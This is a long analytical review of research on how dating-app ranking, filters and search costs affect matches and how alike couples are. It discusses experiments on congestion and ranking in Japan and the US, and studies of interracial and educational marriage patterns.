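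The researchers also tested a two-period version of the game, in which matched couples leave and a good match rate attracts new users. The more the platform could grow this way, the closer its most profitable ranking came to the one that produced the most matches. With no prospect of growth, the platform had no reason to change its ranking. Justin McLeod's argument that happy users bring in their friends therefore holds in this model only for a company with room to grow.

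### Counting the matches someone has time for

The Japanese service CoupLink ranks people by their predicted chance of a match, which sends many men to the same women. Sekiya and colleagues wanted to measure the harm this congestion causes.

Suppose that a woman can expect *m* matches in a day, from many men who each have a small chance. The number she actually gets then roughly follows a Poisson distribution, for which the chance of getting none is e^(−m). If she pursues exactly one match on any day when she has at least one, the expected number she pursues is

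1 − e^(−m)

If m is 5, e^(−5) is about 0.007, so she pursues about 0.99 matches. If the same five expected matches are spread over ten women, with 0.5 each, each woman pursues 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39, for a total of about 3.9. A company that counted only matches would see no difference between the two cases. But a man who matches with the first woman has about a one in five chance of being the match she pursues, while a man who matches with one of the ten has almost a four in five chance.

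Sekiya and colleagues use "date" to mean a match, and call the matches that are pursued "effective dates." To keep their formula simple, they assume that each woman chooses one match a day at random, but they don't claim that people behave this way. The assumption probably overstates how much congestion harms women who can talk to several men at once. The formula also gives no value to choice, although a woman with five matches may like one of them much more than the only match she would otherwise have had.

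Under this assumption, ranking CoupLink users purely by the chance of a match produces many matches that don't lead to dates. The researchers simulated a market of about 8,000 men and 5,000 women, using the service's own predictions for April 7, 2025. With this ranking, each man averaged 0.123 matches a day but only 0.058 effective dates, because more than half of the matches were with women who would have pursued someone else.

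### A limit on exposure

A platform can reduce congestion by limiting how many men it shows each woman to. Sekiya and colleagues instead limit her expected matches, because she notices her likes and matches but never learns how many men have seen her profile. A hundred men who each have a 5% chance of matching with her will bring her, on average, five times as many matches as a hundred men with a 1% chance.

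Their algorithm goes through all the possible pairs, starting with the pair most likely to match. It adds the woman to the man's list only if he has a place left and she is still under her limit. If the limit is 1.5 expected matches a day, a woman reaches it once she is on the lists of 30 men with a 5% chance each of matching with her, or 150 men with a 1% chance each. The researchers prove that this single pass gives the same result as a version of the Gale-Shapley algorithm that takes much longer to run, so a large platform can use the faster algorithm every day.

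In the simulated market, a limit of 1.5 produced 21% fewer matches than CoupLink's existing ranking but 7% more effective dates. A woman's chance of getting at least one match rose by 8%, while a man's fell by 19%. The limit has to be loose, because a tight one keeps apart many pairs who would probably have matched. In a smaller simulation, showing each woman to no more than 25 men reduced matches by 14% without increasing effective dates, while a limit of 40 men increased effective dates by 5%.

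CoupLink then tried the limit of 1.5 on real members. From January 13 to 26, 2026, it used the new ranking in Kanto, the region around Tokyo, and kept the old one in Kansai and Tokai, which include Osaka and Nagoya. If it had split members at random within one city, men under both rankings would have sent likes to the same women, which would have distorted the comparison. The researchers compared how outcomes changed in Kanto and in the other regions over the same days.

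The table shows their estimates. "Women" here means the people who receive the first like and "men" means those who send it, which is the usual pattern on CoupLink. The last column leaves out the top 0.1% of receiver-days (one woman's record for one day).

| Change in Kanto relative to the other regions | Predicted when the lists were made | Actual, all women | Actual, without the top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
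| Likes received per woman | +0.415** | +0.264** | +0.334** |
| Matches per man | −0.003** | −0.002 | +0.003 |
| Effective dates per man | +0.001** | +0.002 | +0.003** |
| Woman's chance of a match | +0.004** | +0.003 | +0.005* |
| Man's chance of a match | −0.001** | −0.001 | +0.002* |
| Messages sent per woman | | −0.004* | 0.000 |
| Messages sent per man | | −0.002 | 0.000 |
| Woman's chance of sending a message | | −0.001 | 0.000 |
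| Man's chance of sending a message | | −0.001* | 0.000 |

*\*\* significant at the 5% level; \* significant at the 10% level only*

The new ranking clearly changed who got attention, and women received more likes on average. But across all users, the researchers found almost no effect on the chance of a match. A woman's chance rose by about three in a thousand and a man's fell by one in a thousand, and neither change is distinguishable from zero. Messaging may have fallen slightly.

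The results look better without the top 0.1%. For everyone else, the new ranking brought more effective dates and probably a slightly better chance of a match. Before the trial, the top 0.1% received 4.6% of all recommendations in Kanto, or 46 times an equal share. CoupLink's ranking had favored women who liked men back unusually often, not simply the most attractive women, but their matches led to an exchange of messages only about a third as often as other women's did.

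Sekiya and colleagues treat this second analysis as a supplementary check, and they got similar results when they left out the top 0.5% or 1%. The analysis is still biased in favor of the new ranking, because the women it leaves out are the ones who lose matches under the limit. It therefore counts the matches that other women gain but not the ones these women lose. The researchers reply that the lost matches were unlikely to lead to conversation, which is plausible given how rarely those women wrote. But messaging didn't rise among everyone else, as it should have if the redistributed matches had been much better.

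The evidence is also thin. The trial compared only two areas, so any local event in Tokyo that fortnight could have affected the results, and the researchers describe their significance tests as suggestive. Sekiya and colleagues registered the trial to run until March 31, but their February paper covers only the first two weeks.

*Reducing Recommendation Inequality via Two-Sided Matching* (Chen, Hsieh and Lin, 2023) reports a more encouraging result from a similar experiment in Taiwan. Spreading a dating platform's recommendations more evenly led to substantially more matched couples than competing algorithms did. The researchers assigned the new ranking at random through the platform's app, according to National Taiwan University. The result may differ from CoupLink's because the new ranking in Taiwan improved on algorithms that recommend a small fraction of users by popularity and similarity,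 while CoupLink already ranked people by mutual interest and had made some adjustments for congestion.

Congestion also occurs outside dating. *Personalized Recommendations Without Inducing Congestion* (2026), a study of high school admissions in New York, cites similar problems with school recommendations in Chile and describes a French public employment service that accounts for congestion when it recommends jobs.

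A platform might also want to spread attention more evenly for fairness, even if that means fewer matches. *Fair Reciprocal Recommendation in Matching Markets* (Tomita and Yokoyama, 2024) defines unfairness as envy, where one member envies another if she would expect more matches with the other's places on people's lists than with her own. To reduce envy, it proposes maximizing the product of members' expected matches instead of the sum. If one ranking gives two women 3 matches and 1 match, and another gives them 1.9 each, the first has the higher sum (4 against 3.8) but the second has the higher product (3.61 against 3). In tests on synthetic and real data, a method based on this idea almost eliminated envy while keeping the number of matches competitive with other methods.

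### More matches from fewer likes in Texas

The strongest evidence that ranking changes the number of matches comes from the US app that Gilbert described. Rios, Saban and Zheng (2022), in *Improving Match Rates in Dating Markets Through Assortment Optimization*, worked with the company, which had about 800,000 active users. The company wanted to maximize matches, but its algorithm favored profiles that users would like, whether or not they would be liked back. The researchers' version also predicted whether the like would be returned.

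Researchers tested a new matchmaking algorithm in Houston from August 19 to 25, 2020, while Austin and Dallas–Fort Worth kept the old one. Matches in Houston rose from 704 in the week before to 890, although the app showed about the same number of profiles and likes fell from 11,083 to 10,091. In the other two cities combined, matches barely changed, from 2,014 to 2,004. The researchers estimate that the new algorithm added about 27 matches a day in Houston, an increase of at least 27%, and a second experiment in Austin supported the result. The algorithm had this effect even though it freely chose only 38% of the profiles people saw, with the rest constrained by the company's rules.

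The test lasted only one week, but the researchers' figures mostly rule out the possibility that the new algorithm succeeded only by using up a stock of old likes. This was a concern because most matches formed when the app showed someone a person who had already liked them, and the new algorithm showed more of these profiles than the old one did. Matches from likes given before the week began fell from 415 to 403, while matches from likes given during the week rose from 267 to 436, which accounts for nearly all of the increase. People in Houston also gave more than twice as many new likes that week as the app used up, so the stock was still growing.

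The algorithm's other new feature was that it responded to a user's recent matches. Rios and colleagues couldn't measure how matches affect later likes by comparing people who had many matches with people who had few, because a good date elsewhere, for example, might reduce both a person's matches and the number of people they like. They also couldn't assign matches at random, because the other person has to agree.

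The researchers took advantage of an accident of the software. Until May 17, 2019, the app hid people who had been inactive for more than 45 days, even from members they had liked before they left. It then began to show them, and members who liked an absent admirer back got a match at once. The researchers compared 6,412 members who saw an absent admirer with 8,398 whose similar admirers stayed hidden, for example because those admirers had moved away or disabled their profiles. The first group got an average of about 0.23 more matches per member.

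Each extra match made a member 3.2 to 6.3% less likely to like the next profiles they saw. This published estimate is smaller than the 8 to 15% in Gilbert's article, which appeared two months earlier. The extra matches were with people who had stopped using the app, so long conversations with them can't explain the drop. Members may have been hoping for a reply or felt less need to keep looking. The researchers measured the drop within about three days, so it shows only that people become pickier for a while after a match. In their simulations, about a fifth of the new algorithm's gain came from allowing for this effect. When a member had several recent matches, the algorithm tended to show them more attractive profiles and delay showing people who had already liked them, which kept the member's rate of liking steadier.

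### Whose preferences to rank by

*Your Preference or Mine?* (Shi and Zhang, 2019) tested more directly what happens when a platform considers the other person's wishes. The study used a US dating site that had more than a million members and had never recommended anyone before. Throughout the study, members could still search by criteria such as age and location.

The researchers randomly assigned 10,755 members to four groups and gave each member a list of up to 100 people, updated daily. One group saw people who resembled those they had visited or written to in the past, under the title "People you might prefer". A second group saw people who resembled those who had approached them, under the title "People who might prefer you". The third group's list was based on past conversations in which both sides had shown interest. The control group saw popular members in random order. The first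 three lists used the same algorithm and profile details, and differed only in whose past interest the algorithm learned from.

Over the next week, all three personalized lists led people to write more messages than the control list did, with no clear difference among the three. But members whose list reflected only their own preferences tended to write to the most popular people on it, while members shown people likely to prefer them, and members with the mutual list, chose people slightly less popular than the ones they passed over. These two groups also got more replies and matches per message. Shi and Zhang count a match only after three rounds of conversation, a much harder test than a mutual like. The effects were small in absolute terms because most members wrote to nobody on their lists that week.

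The titles make this experiment hard to interpret. Members knew from the second list's title that the people on it might prefer them, and that alone could have encouraged them to write. OkCupid found that people act more like a good match when told they are one, so this is a serious possibility. Shi and Zhang acknowledge that they can't separate the title's effect from the list's. The groups also shared one pool of potential partners, so a woman busy with messages from one group had less time for messages from another. CoupLink and the Texas app avoided this problem by comparing regions.

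When members searched for people themselves, all the groups sent about the same number of messages, to people of about the same popularity. A list could therefore lead someone to write to less popular people without making them look for such people in their own searches, at least within a week.

### From matches to couples

Together, these studies give good reason to accept the first premise. In Houston, a new ranking produced many more matches from the same number of profiles, and Chen and colleagues' experiment in Taiwan also supports the premise. A ranking can redistribute a great deal of attention while barely changing how many people find a match, as CoupLink's result shows, but it can still change which people find one.

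None of these researchers tracked whether matches led to relationships. The closest outcomes they measured were three rounds of conversation, in Shi and Zhang's study, and messages on CoupLink, which didn't increase. A 27% rise in matches could lead to 27% more couples if the extra matches are as promising as the others, but it could lead to hardly any more if the extra matches are mostly between people with a mild interest in each other, or if those people would soon have met someone else anyway.

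The experiments also don't show whether the new matches were between more similar people. Suppose that 60 of every 100 matches on an app are between people with the same level of education. A better ranking might produce 127 matches, of which 76 are between such people. The share is still about 60%, so the app has created more matches without making the people in them more alike. The share could rise, since people may be most likely to return a like from someone similar. It could also fall under a limit on exposure, because men would see women further down their lists. Rios and colleagues' predictions used both people's race, religion and education, so the data for checking this in Texas probably exist.

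## Whether online dating makes couples more alike

The evidence on the second premise, that changes in matches carry through to couples, comes from marriage records and surveys that ask people how they met. Most of it concerns homogamy, partnership between people who share a trait such as race, education or age. Its opposite is heterogamy. If dating platforms change who pairs up with whom, homogamy should rise or fall as the platforms spread.

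### Measuring homogamy

The percentage of couples who share a trait depends on the sizes of the groups as well as on people's preferences. Suppose that 80% of a town's men and women belong to one group and 20% to another, and that they pair off at random. Both partners come from the large group in 64% of couples (0.8 × 0.8) and from the small group in 4% (0.2 × 0.2), so 68% of couples are same-group. If the split shifts to 70% and 30%, random pairing gives 49% plus 9%, or 58%, a drop of ten points without any change in preferences.

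The United States became more diverse in the same years that dating moved online, so the share of same-race marriages would probably have fallen somewhat without any apps. Researchers try to remove this effect by measuring sorting, the degree to which similar people pair more often than chance would produce. A common measure, which Imamura, Otani and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Assortativeness*, examine in detail, is the aggregate likelihood ratio:

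ratio = same-group couples observed / same-group couples expected from random pairing

A ratio of 1 means no sorting, and higher values mean more sorting. Another measure, the odds ratio, multiplies the numbers of the two kinds of same-group couple and divides the result by the product of the numbers of the two kinds of mixed couple. A third measure is where a town falls between random pairing and complete separation. The table applies all three to an invented town before and after its population changes.

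| | Groups of 80% and 20% | Groups of 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Same-group couples observed | 85% | 80% |
| Same-group couples expected at random | 68% | 58% |
| Aggregate likelihood ratio | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Odds ratio | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| Distance from random pairing to complete separation | 53% | 52% |

Sorting has risen by the first measure, fallen by the second and barely moved by the third because the measures treat group sizes differently. The likelihood ratio has a ceiling that depends on group sizes. If everyone married within their own group, it would be 1.47 in the first column and 1.72 in the second. The odds ratio avoids that problem but doesn't extend naturally to more than two groups. Imamura and colleagues cite work by Pierre-André Chiappori and others showing that, in real data too, conclusions about changes in educational sorting depend on the measure.

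The ordinary ratio also doesn't measure how far apart partners are on traits with many values. With one-year age groups, it counts a couple aged 30 and 31 as mixed, just like a couple aged 30 and 50. Weighted versions of the ratio give partial credit when partners' values are close.

Imamura and colleagues also applied their measures to IBJ, a Japanese marriage agency that checks its members' ages and incomes against official documents. IBJ records each pair's progress from an application to meet, through a "pre-relationship" and a serious relationship, to a proposal. Sorting was much stronger by age than by income or height. Sorting by age grew between the application and the pre-relationship, and again by the serious relationship, but changed little at the proposal.

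The agency's clients want to marry, so users of an ordinary app may behave differently. But the pattern suggests that first contacts don't reliably predict who becomes a couple. If pairs with a large age gap tend to drop out before marriage, a platform could introduce many more of them without producing many more such marriages.

### A wider pool, filters, ranking and self-selection

Dating platforms could change how alike couples are by widening the pool of potential partners, letting people filter that pool, or ranking it for them. Couples who met online could also differ from other couples just because different people choose to date online.

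A wider pool of potential partners can make couples less alike. Suppose a woman knows nine single men of her own race and one of another, and race plays no part in whom she likes. There is a one in ten chance that the man she likes best is of another race. If she then meets ten strangers online, five of each race, the chance rises to six in twenty, or 30%. Ortega and Hergovich modeled this mechanism in *The Strength of Absent Ties* (2017). In their model, people mostly know others of their own race and can marry only someone they are connected to. Online dating adds connections to strangers, and even a few of these lead to rapid racial integration in the model.

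The result depends heavily on the assumption that people in the model choose partners by personality and don't care about race. In that case, people of different races stay apart only because they don't know each other, and adding acquaintances removes that barrier. If people do care, a wider pool can have the opposite effect. Someone who wants a partner of the same religion and education might know nobody suitable offline and find fifty online.

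Filters make that search easier. Ranking can also turn a mild racial preference into strong separation without anyone choosing it. Suppose an app shows a man women of several races, and he likes 20% of those of his own race and 15% of the others. The women like him back at the same rates. If the app shows him both groups equally often, 36% of his matches will be with women of other races. An app that ranks by the chance of a mutual like scores a same-race pair at 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and a mixed pair at 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. If it used only these averages and had enough women of his own race to fill his list, it would show him only them. Real systems make a separate prediction for each pair, so his list would tilt toward his own race without excluding everyone else.

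Self-selection could make couples who met online differ from other couples even if platforms had no effect. If young people in cities are both more open to interracial relationships and more likely to use apps, couples who met online will be interracial more often than others. Many of those people might have found a partner of another race anyway.

### Tinder, Match.com and interracial marriage

The most detailed US study of these questions is *The Rise of Online Dating and Heterogamous Marriages* (Hwang, de Paula and Yang, 2026). It uses records from the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, on 766,074 people who married between 2008 and 2018. About 88% had married someone of their own race, and 44% had married someone with the same level of education.

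The survey has no question about how couples met, so Hwang and colleagues used Google searches to estimate how popular each of eleven platforms was in every state and year. Because Google Trends gives only relative figures, they combined its data with estimates of absolute search numbers from another tool, then divided by population.

They then tested whether same-race marriages fell more in states where a platform's popularity rose more. Their regression controls for fixed differences between states, nationwide changes, and steady trends within each state, racial group and level of education. It also controls for each person's race and the racial makeup of the state's population, which corrects for much of the effect of changing group sizes. The table shows results for the platforms with a clear effect on either outcome, and for Tinder and Hinge.

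| Platform | Race filter in 2022 | Change in same-race marriages | Change in same-education marriages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tinder | None | −0.9* | −0.2 |
| eHarmony | Subscribers only | −0.4** | +0.4 |
| Match.com | Subscribers only | +0.5** | −0.2 |
| Zoosk | All members | +0.5** | −0.2 |
| Hinge | All members | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Coffee Meets Bagel | All members | 0.0 | −0.4** |

*Percentage points for each one-standard-deviation rise in the platform's local popularity. \*\* significant at the 5% level; \* significant at the 10% level only*

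Tinder has the largest estimate, but it is significant only at the 10% level when the regression includes all eleven platforms. It is significant at the 5% level when Tinder is the only platform in the regression, and also when the data cover only the years around Tinder's full launch in 2013. The association was stronger among people born after 1980 and people with internet access at home, as one would expect if the app were responsible.

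The evidence on education is weak. Tinder seemed to reduce same-education marriages when it was the only platform in the regression, but this result disappeared once the other platforms were included. Eleven platforms and two outcomes give 22 estimates, and chance alone would make about one of them significant at the 5% level. Four were significant, so the results for smaller platforms deserve some caution.

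The pattern only partly matches the filters each platform offers. Tinder, which has no race filter, is associated with fewer same-race marriages, while Match.com and Zoosk, which have one, are associated with more. But eHarmony also has a race filter and is associated with fewer, and Coffee Meets Bagel is associated with fewer same-education marriages even though it has an education filter. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the kind of people each platform attracts and how it matches them also matter.

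They write that the Tinder effect accounts for nearly 30% of the three-point fall in same-race marriages between 2008 and 2018. They are comparing the effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in Tinder's popularity with the fall over the whole decade. To estimate how much of the fall Tinder caused, one would also need to know how much its popularity rose in each state.

The estimate also looks large given how few couples meet on Tinder. In a separate survey by the same researchers, about a quarter of serious relationships had begun on a dating platform, and a fifth of those on Tinder, or about one in twenty overall. If a one-standard-deviation rise in popularity led one in twenty newlyweds to meet on Tinder, those couples would have to be 18 percentage points less likely to be same-race than the couples they would have formed without it. If it led one in ten to meet there, the figure would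 be nine points. The second case may be closer to the truth, since many of the relationships in the survey began before Tinder existed, but nine points would still be a large difference.

Hwang and colleagues set out two assumptions that a causal reading also needs. One is that same-race marriage would have followed similar trends everywhere without the apps. They compared the quarter of states where Tinder became most popular with the rest and found no difference in trend before 2013. The two groups diverged afterwards, although only the change one year after launch was clearly negative on its own. When they compared the top half of states with the bottom half, the later difference was no longer significant at the 5% level.

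The other assumption, which no test can confirm, is that a given rise in popularity would have had the same effect in any state. Tinder may have caught on fastest where people were already most ready to date across racial lines. The researchers tried to account for this by including each state's racial attitudes, as measured by a large online test of bias. They also warn that their index measures how much attention a platform gets, not how many people use it. Someone who has read a news story about Tinder may search for it without opening the app.

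### What daters said about race filters

Hwang and colleagues ran their own survey in early 2022 to find out who had dated online and how. The 1,986 respondents were all Black or White and aged roughly 31 to 51. They listed their serious relationships (marriages, engagements and periods of living together) and said how each had begun.

Women were 12 percentage points less likely than comparable men to have dated online, and LGBTQ respondents were 10 points more likely than others. People with higher incomes and those in densely populated places were also more likely to have tried it. This self-selection makes a simple comparison of online and offline couples misleading.

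Among those who had dated online, 59% had filtered by age, 47% by distance, 23% by race and 15% by education, while 19% had used no filter. People who said they preferred a partner of their own race were more likely to filter by race, and people who wanted a highly educated partner were more likely to filter by education.

The researchers then looked at 402 people who had each had at least two serious relationships, for a total of 976 relationships, and compared partners the same person had met online with those they had met offline. This controls for lasting differences between people who date online and people who don't, but not for changes in the same person over time. Someone may have been 22 when they met one partner at college and 35 when they met the next on an app.

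Overall, partners met online were three points less likely to be of the respondent's own race, which is not distinguishable from zero. The results differed by place:

- In densely populated states, partners met online were nine points less likely to be of the same race, significant only at the 10% level. The difference vanished for people with a strong preference for their own race, whether or not they had used a filter.
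- In sparsely populated states, meeting online made no clear difference overall. But for people who had used a race filter, it went with a much higher chance of a same-race partner, about 33 points more than for those who hadn't. This came almost entirely from people who also had a strong same-race preference.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that people in sparsely populated states who want a same-race partner have trouble finding one offline, so a filter helps them more. This is plausible, but the 33-point figure is very imprecise. With the margin of error, it could be anywhere from about 4 to 62 points, because the sample had only 195 people and only a minority of them had used the filter. The survey asked whether people had ever filtered by race, but not which races they had selected or whether they had used the filter when they met a particular partner. Experiments that change a platform's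 features can more directly test what filters do.

Meeting online was also associated with a five-point higher chance of having a college-educated partner, though this was again significant only at the 10% level. Using an education filter made no clear difference. Relationships that began online lasted about as long as the same person's other relationships.

### Comparing couples who met online and offline

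*Online Exogamy Reconsidered* (Reuben Thomas, 2020) compares couples directly on race, education, religion, politics and age, using the US survey How Couples Meet and Stay Together. Hwang and colleagues say it shows that online dating has contributed to the rise in heterogamous (dissimilar) couples, in line with their own findings on race.

*Dating apps tend to encourage age similarity rather than diversity* (Dolan, 2026) describes a more recent analysis of the same survey series by Jisu Park of the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research. The analysis is less clear on race and education but finds that online couples are closer in age. Park used the 2017 survey, which covered 2,994 people in different-sex relationships and 298 in same-sex ones. Across the whole sample, couples who had met online were no more or less likely to share a race or level of education than those who had met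 offline, but they had 37% lower odds of an age gap of six years or more. If a quarter of offline couples had such a gap, about 17% of online couples would.

Park found that same-sex couples who had met online tended to be closer in age than those who had met offline. Same-sex couples were also much more likely than different-sex couples to have met online (32% against 10%) and more likely to have an age gap of six years or more (41% against 25%). Comparing only the two groups could make it look as if apps widen age gaps, because it mixes the groups' habits with the effect of the platform. Without apps, the difference in age gaps between same-sex and different-sex couples would probably be larger.

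The age result fits people's reports that they filtered by age more than by anything else. But because nobody assigned couples to meet online or offline, Park's data can't separate the effect of a platform's design from the preferences of the people who choose to use it. The data also include few same-sex couples, so the finding that those who met online were more often interracial is less certain.

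Results may differ in other countries. In a 2016 study of South Korea, Soohyung Lee used verified information about spouses to compare marriages that began through an online dating service with marriages that began in other ways. Hwang and colleagues summarize the study as finding that the service reduced sorting by occupation and by where people lived but increased sorting by education and other demographic traits. A platform can therefore make couples more alike in some traits and less alike in others, which a single measure of sorting would not show.

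### A study that points the other way on race

Ershov, Fong and Yildirim (2026), in *What Happens When Dating Goes Online?*, reach a different conclusion about race. Using records from panels of internet and phone users, they measured how often people in each US county used dating websites between 2002 and 2013 and dating apps between 2017 and 2023. They compared this use with the makeup of the county's married couples a year later.

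Dating websites had no detectable effect on the share of same-race couples but reduced the share of couples with the same level of education, mostly because more women had husbands less educated than themselves. Dating apps had no clear effect on education, but a 1% rise in their use increased the share of same-race couples by 0.064%. In both periods, more online dating was associated with fewer couples in which both partners had jobs.

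These results depend on the study's method. Ordinary regressions found no significant effect on any of the sorting outcomes. Effects appeared only when the researchers used dating activity in counties 20 to 100 kilometres away to predict local activity. This approach assumes that more users nearby make an app more useful locally but don't otherwise change local marriages. It works well only when nearby activity strongly predicts local activity. By a common rule of thumb, the test statistic should be at least 10, but it was about 2 for apps and 3 for websites. Ershov and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and report that randomly chosen counties produced no such effects. That is some reassurance, but neighbouring counties may share trends in migration or housing that affect who marries whom.

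The size of the race result is also hard to believe. It implies that a 10% rise in app use would increase the share of same-race couples by nearly 0.6 percentage points within about a year. But the study counts all married couples, most of whom married years earlier. Suppose one couple in thirty is newly married and 12% of those would ordinarily be interracial, as in Hwang and colleagues' data. Even if every newlywed couple were same-race, the share among all couples would rise by only 0.4 points. Divorces, moves between counties and effects that build up over several years could add to the change, but the estimate still seems too large.

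The listed controls include a county's population, income, age and sex balance, but not its racial makeup, so the share of same-race couples could have changed just because the racial groups changed size. Hwang and colleagues looked only at new marriages and did control for racial makeup, so their results deserve more weight on this point. The two studies also cover different years and measure different things, since one separates the platforms and the other combines them. If Tinder and Match.com do have opposite effects, the effect of online dating will depend on which platforms people use.

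### The claim about income inequality

A September 2024 Bloomberg story, *Online dating lets us look for similar education levels* (Tanzi, 2024), made the much larger claim that Americans had increasingly married people like themselves since dating apps appeared, and that this accounted for about half the rise in household income inequality between 1980 and 2020. The story also attributed to the apps a three-point rise in the Gini coefficient, which measures inequality from 0, where every household has the same income, to 100, where one household has all the income.

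Sorting can affect inequality between households. Suppose one man earns $100,000 and another earns $20,000, and two women earn the same amounts. If the high earners marry each other, one household has $200,000 and the other $40,000. If each high earner marries a low earner, both households have $120,000.

Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino (2024), in *Marriage Market Sorting in the U.S.*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found that sorting, the tendency of people to marry someone like themselves, barely changed between 2008 and 2021, as online dating spread. The long-run increase in sorting began decades earlier, and they attribute it mainly to more women working and going to college. Men became less likely to look for a wife who would stay at home, and women became more likely to choose a husband with the same education as their own.

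The timing alone rules out most of the press claim. According to the paper, 2% of married couples had met online in 1998, so apps and websites can't explain much of a change that started in 1980. The paper gives conflicting figures for 2008, 20% in one place and less than 10% in another, but with either figure, most of the growth in online dating came while sorting was stable.

The "half" in the headline claim also applies only to households with a married couple. The researchers kept the income of each type of couple at its 2008–2021 level and changed who was married to whom, so the calculation leaves out changes in what each type of couple earns, such as faster growth in pay at the top. They then compared the result with random pairing. About half of the calculated increase in inequality would have happened even with random pairing, because the mix of people had changed. The other half,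 about three Gini points, came from stronger sorting.

Even the direction of partner choice's effect on income inequality depends on the version of the model. In the 2024 paper, people's choice of partner makes incomes in recent years slightly more unequal than random pairing would. In another draft, Cheremukhin, Restrepo-Echavarria and Tutino found that choice makes them substantially more equal, because it produces many marriages between high and low earners. Neither draft shows a noticeable change in sorting as search technology improved.

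Two days before the Bloomberg story, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis accurately summarized the result as "minimal changes since 2008" in *From Dating to Marriage* (2024), a blog post about the research. In a later Bloomberg column, *What Really Changed the Marriage Market*, Carmichael (2024) also interpreted the result this way, writing that dating apps had not made it any easier to find a soulmate and that this had surprised the researchers.

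That conclusion about apps is less secure than the finding on sorting, because it depends more on the model. In the model, people decide how much effort to spend looking for a particular kind of partner. If searching had become easier, people would have become pickier and couples more alike. Since neither happened, Cheremukhin and colleagues conclude that searching had not become easier, perhaps because people can evaluate only so many candidates however many an app offers. But the marriage data show only how strong preferences are relative to how hard it is to search. If preferences weakened while searching became easier, the two changes could cancel out.

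A stable national pattern could also hide effects that offset each other, such as fewer same-race marriages through Tinder and more through Match.com. The stable pattern is still strong evidence against the claim that apps drove a large rise in inequality. Hwang and colleagues found the clearest effects of dating platforms on sorting by race, but race accounts for only about 5% of the sorting-related increase in inequality in the Federal Reserve paper. Education and skill account for about two-thirds, and the US evidence that platforms changed sorting by education is weak.

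### Why ranking is so hard to isolate

The evidence moderately supports the second premise if the premise is about dating platforms in general. Platforms probably bring some couples closer in age, and Tinder probably increased interracial marriage in the US, though perhaps by less than the main estimate suggests. There is almost no support for the premise if it is about ranking in particular.

When Tinder becomes popular in a state, people there gain a larger pool of strangers, an app without a race filter, and Tinder's ranking all at once, so a regression on Tinder's popularity measures their combined effect. Comparing platforms doesn't separate these causes, because Tinder and Match.com also differ in their members, their prices and what their profiles show. Ershov and colleagues name recommendation algorithms as one way apps might increase sorting, but say they can't identify which mechanism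 is responsible.

Surveys of couples don't solve the problem, because they record that two people met on an app but not whether one found the other through a search, near the top of a list or after an hour of swiping. They also don't record which people the app never showed them. Couples would have trouble answering questions about this, since members don't know why they saw one profile before another and companies change their rankings without announcing it.

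A convincing test would randomly assign members to different rankings, as the experiments on matches did, and ask them years later whom they had married. To have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point change in the share of same-race marriages at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 17,500 married couples under each ranking. If one match in a hundred led to marriage, that would require 1.75 million matches per group. The app that tested a new ranking in Houston produced 890 matches there in a week, and at that rate each group would take nearly forty years. Detecting a five-point change would require only about 800 couples per group, or 80,000 matches, which a large platform could easily supply.

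## How filters and search costs change who pairs with whom

A platform can change one feature for some of its members and see within weeks whether they match with people more or less like themselves, whereas learning whom they marry takes years. Researchers have tested several features that affect how hard it is to search for a partner and to learn whether that person is interested.

### Sorting without a taste for similarity

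Finding a partner and learning whether the interest is mutual can take time, money and effort, and can bring the discomfort of being turned down. These search costs can produce sorting even if people don't care whether a partner resembles them.

Suppose Omar is equally attracted to women in his own group and in another group. A match is worth 10 points to him, and the effort of writing a message subtracts 1. He expects 20% of the women in his own group to respond, but only 8% of the others. A message to a woman in his own group is therefore worth 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 point, and a message to a woman in the other is worth 0.08 × 10 − 1 = −0.2. He writes only to women in his own group, so all his matches come from it. If writing took no effort, he would write to everyone. With 50 women in each group, he could then expect 10 matches from his own group and 4 from the other, so 29% of his matches would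 be mixed.

Omar may also be wrong about the 8%. If women in both groups would reply equally often, nobody in the example prefers their own group, but he still matches only with women from his own. He won't discover his mistake, because he never writes to the women whose replies would reveal it.

Some people have good reason to expect little interest. *Redesign dating apps to lessen racial bias, study recommends* (Lefkowitz, 2018) reports that Black online daters are ten times more likely to message white people than white people are to message them. It also reports that people who receive a message from someone of another race become more likely to take part in interracial exchanges. Their tastes may have changed, or they may have wrongly expected rejection before. If an app told Omar that a particular woman from the other group had already liked him, he might then put her chance of responding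 at 50%, which would make writing to her worth 4 points.

### Telling people who likes them

Yoo, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Search Frictions and Sorting in Two-Sided Markets*, analyzed a 2016 experiment in which a dating platform gave a randomly chosen half of 100,000 new users a premium feature free for a month. The feature displayed a heart on the profile of anyone who had already liked them. The other half could find this out only by liking the person first. Likes were free and unlimited, so the feature mainly removed the worry of not being liked back.

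The researchers studied 15,805 heterosexual users who viewed profiles one at a time on the mobile app. They counted a match when a user wrote first and the two people went on to exchange at least four messages, two each way. Women with the feature made an average of 0.41 matches with people who had already liked them, compared with 0.32 for women without it. For men, the averages were 0.28 with the feature and 0.25 without it.

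The table shows how different the two people in each match were. The researchers measured each user's desirability by how many people had written to them in the month before the feature began, then divided users into thirds.

| Difference between the two people | Admirers, without feature | Admirers, with feature | Others, without feature | Others, with feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age gap (years) | 4.11 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 5.14 |
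| Education gap (years) | 1.72 | 1.99 | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| Different race | 57% | 61% | 58% | 56% |
| Different body type | 57% | 63% | 64% | 59% |
| Desirability gap (in thirds) | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

Matches with admirers became less similar in age, education, race and body type, but more similar in desirability. All five changes are significant at the 5% level, although those for race and education only barely are. Matches with other people showed no consistent change.

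The effect on all matches was smaller. When the two kinds of match are weighted by their numbers, the feature raised the average age gap from 4.7 to 4.9 years. The share of matches between people of different races rose only from 57.5% to 58.1%, which could easily be chance, and couples became slightly more alike in body type. There may also have been little racial sorting to remove, since random pairing would make about 57% of couples in this sample mixed, almost exactly the share without the feature. This comparison is rough because people mostly see others who live nearby, and some areas are less diverse than the whole sample.

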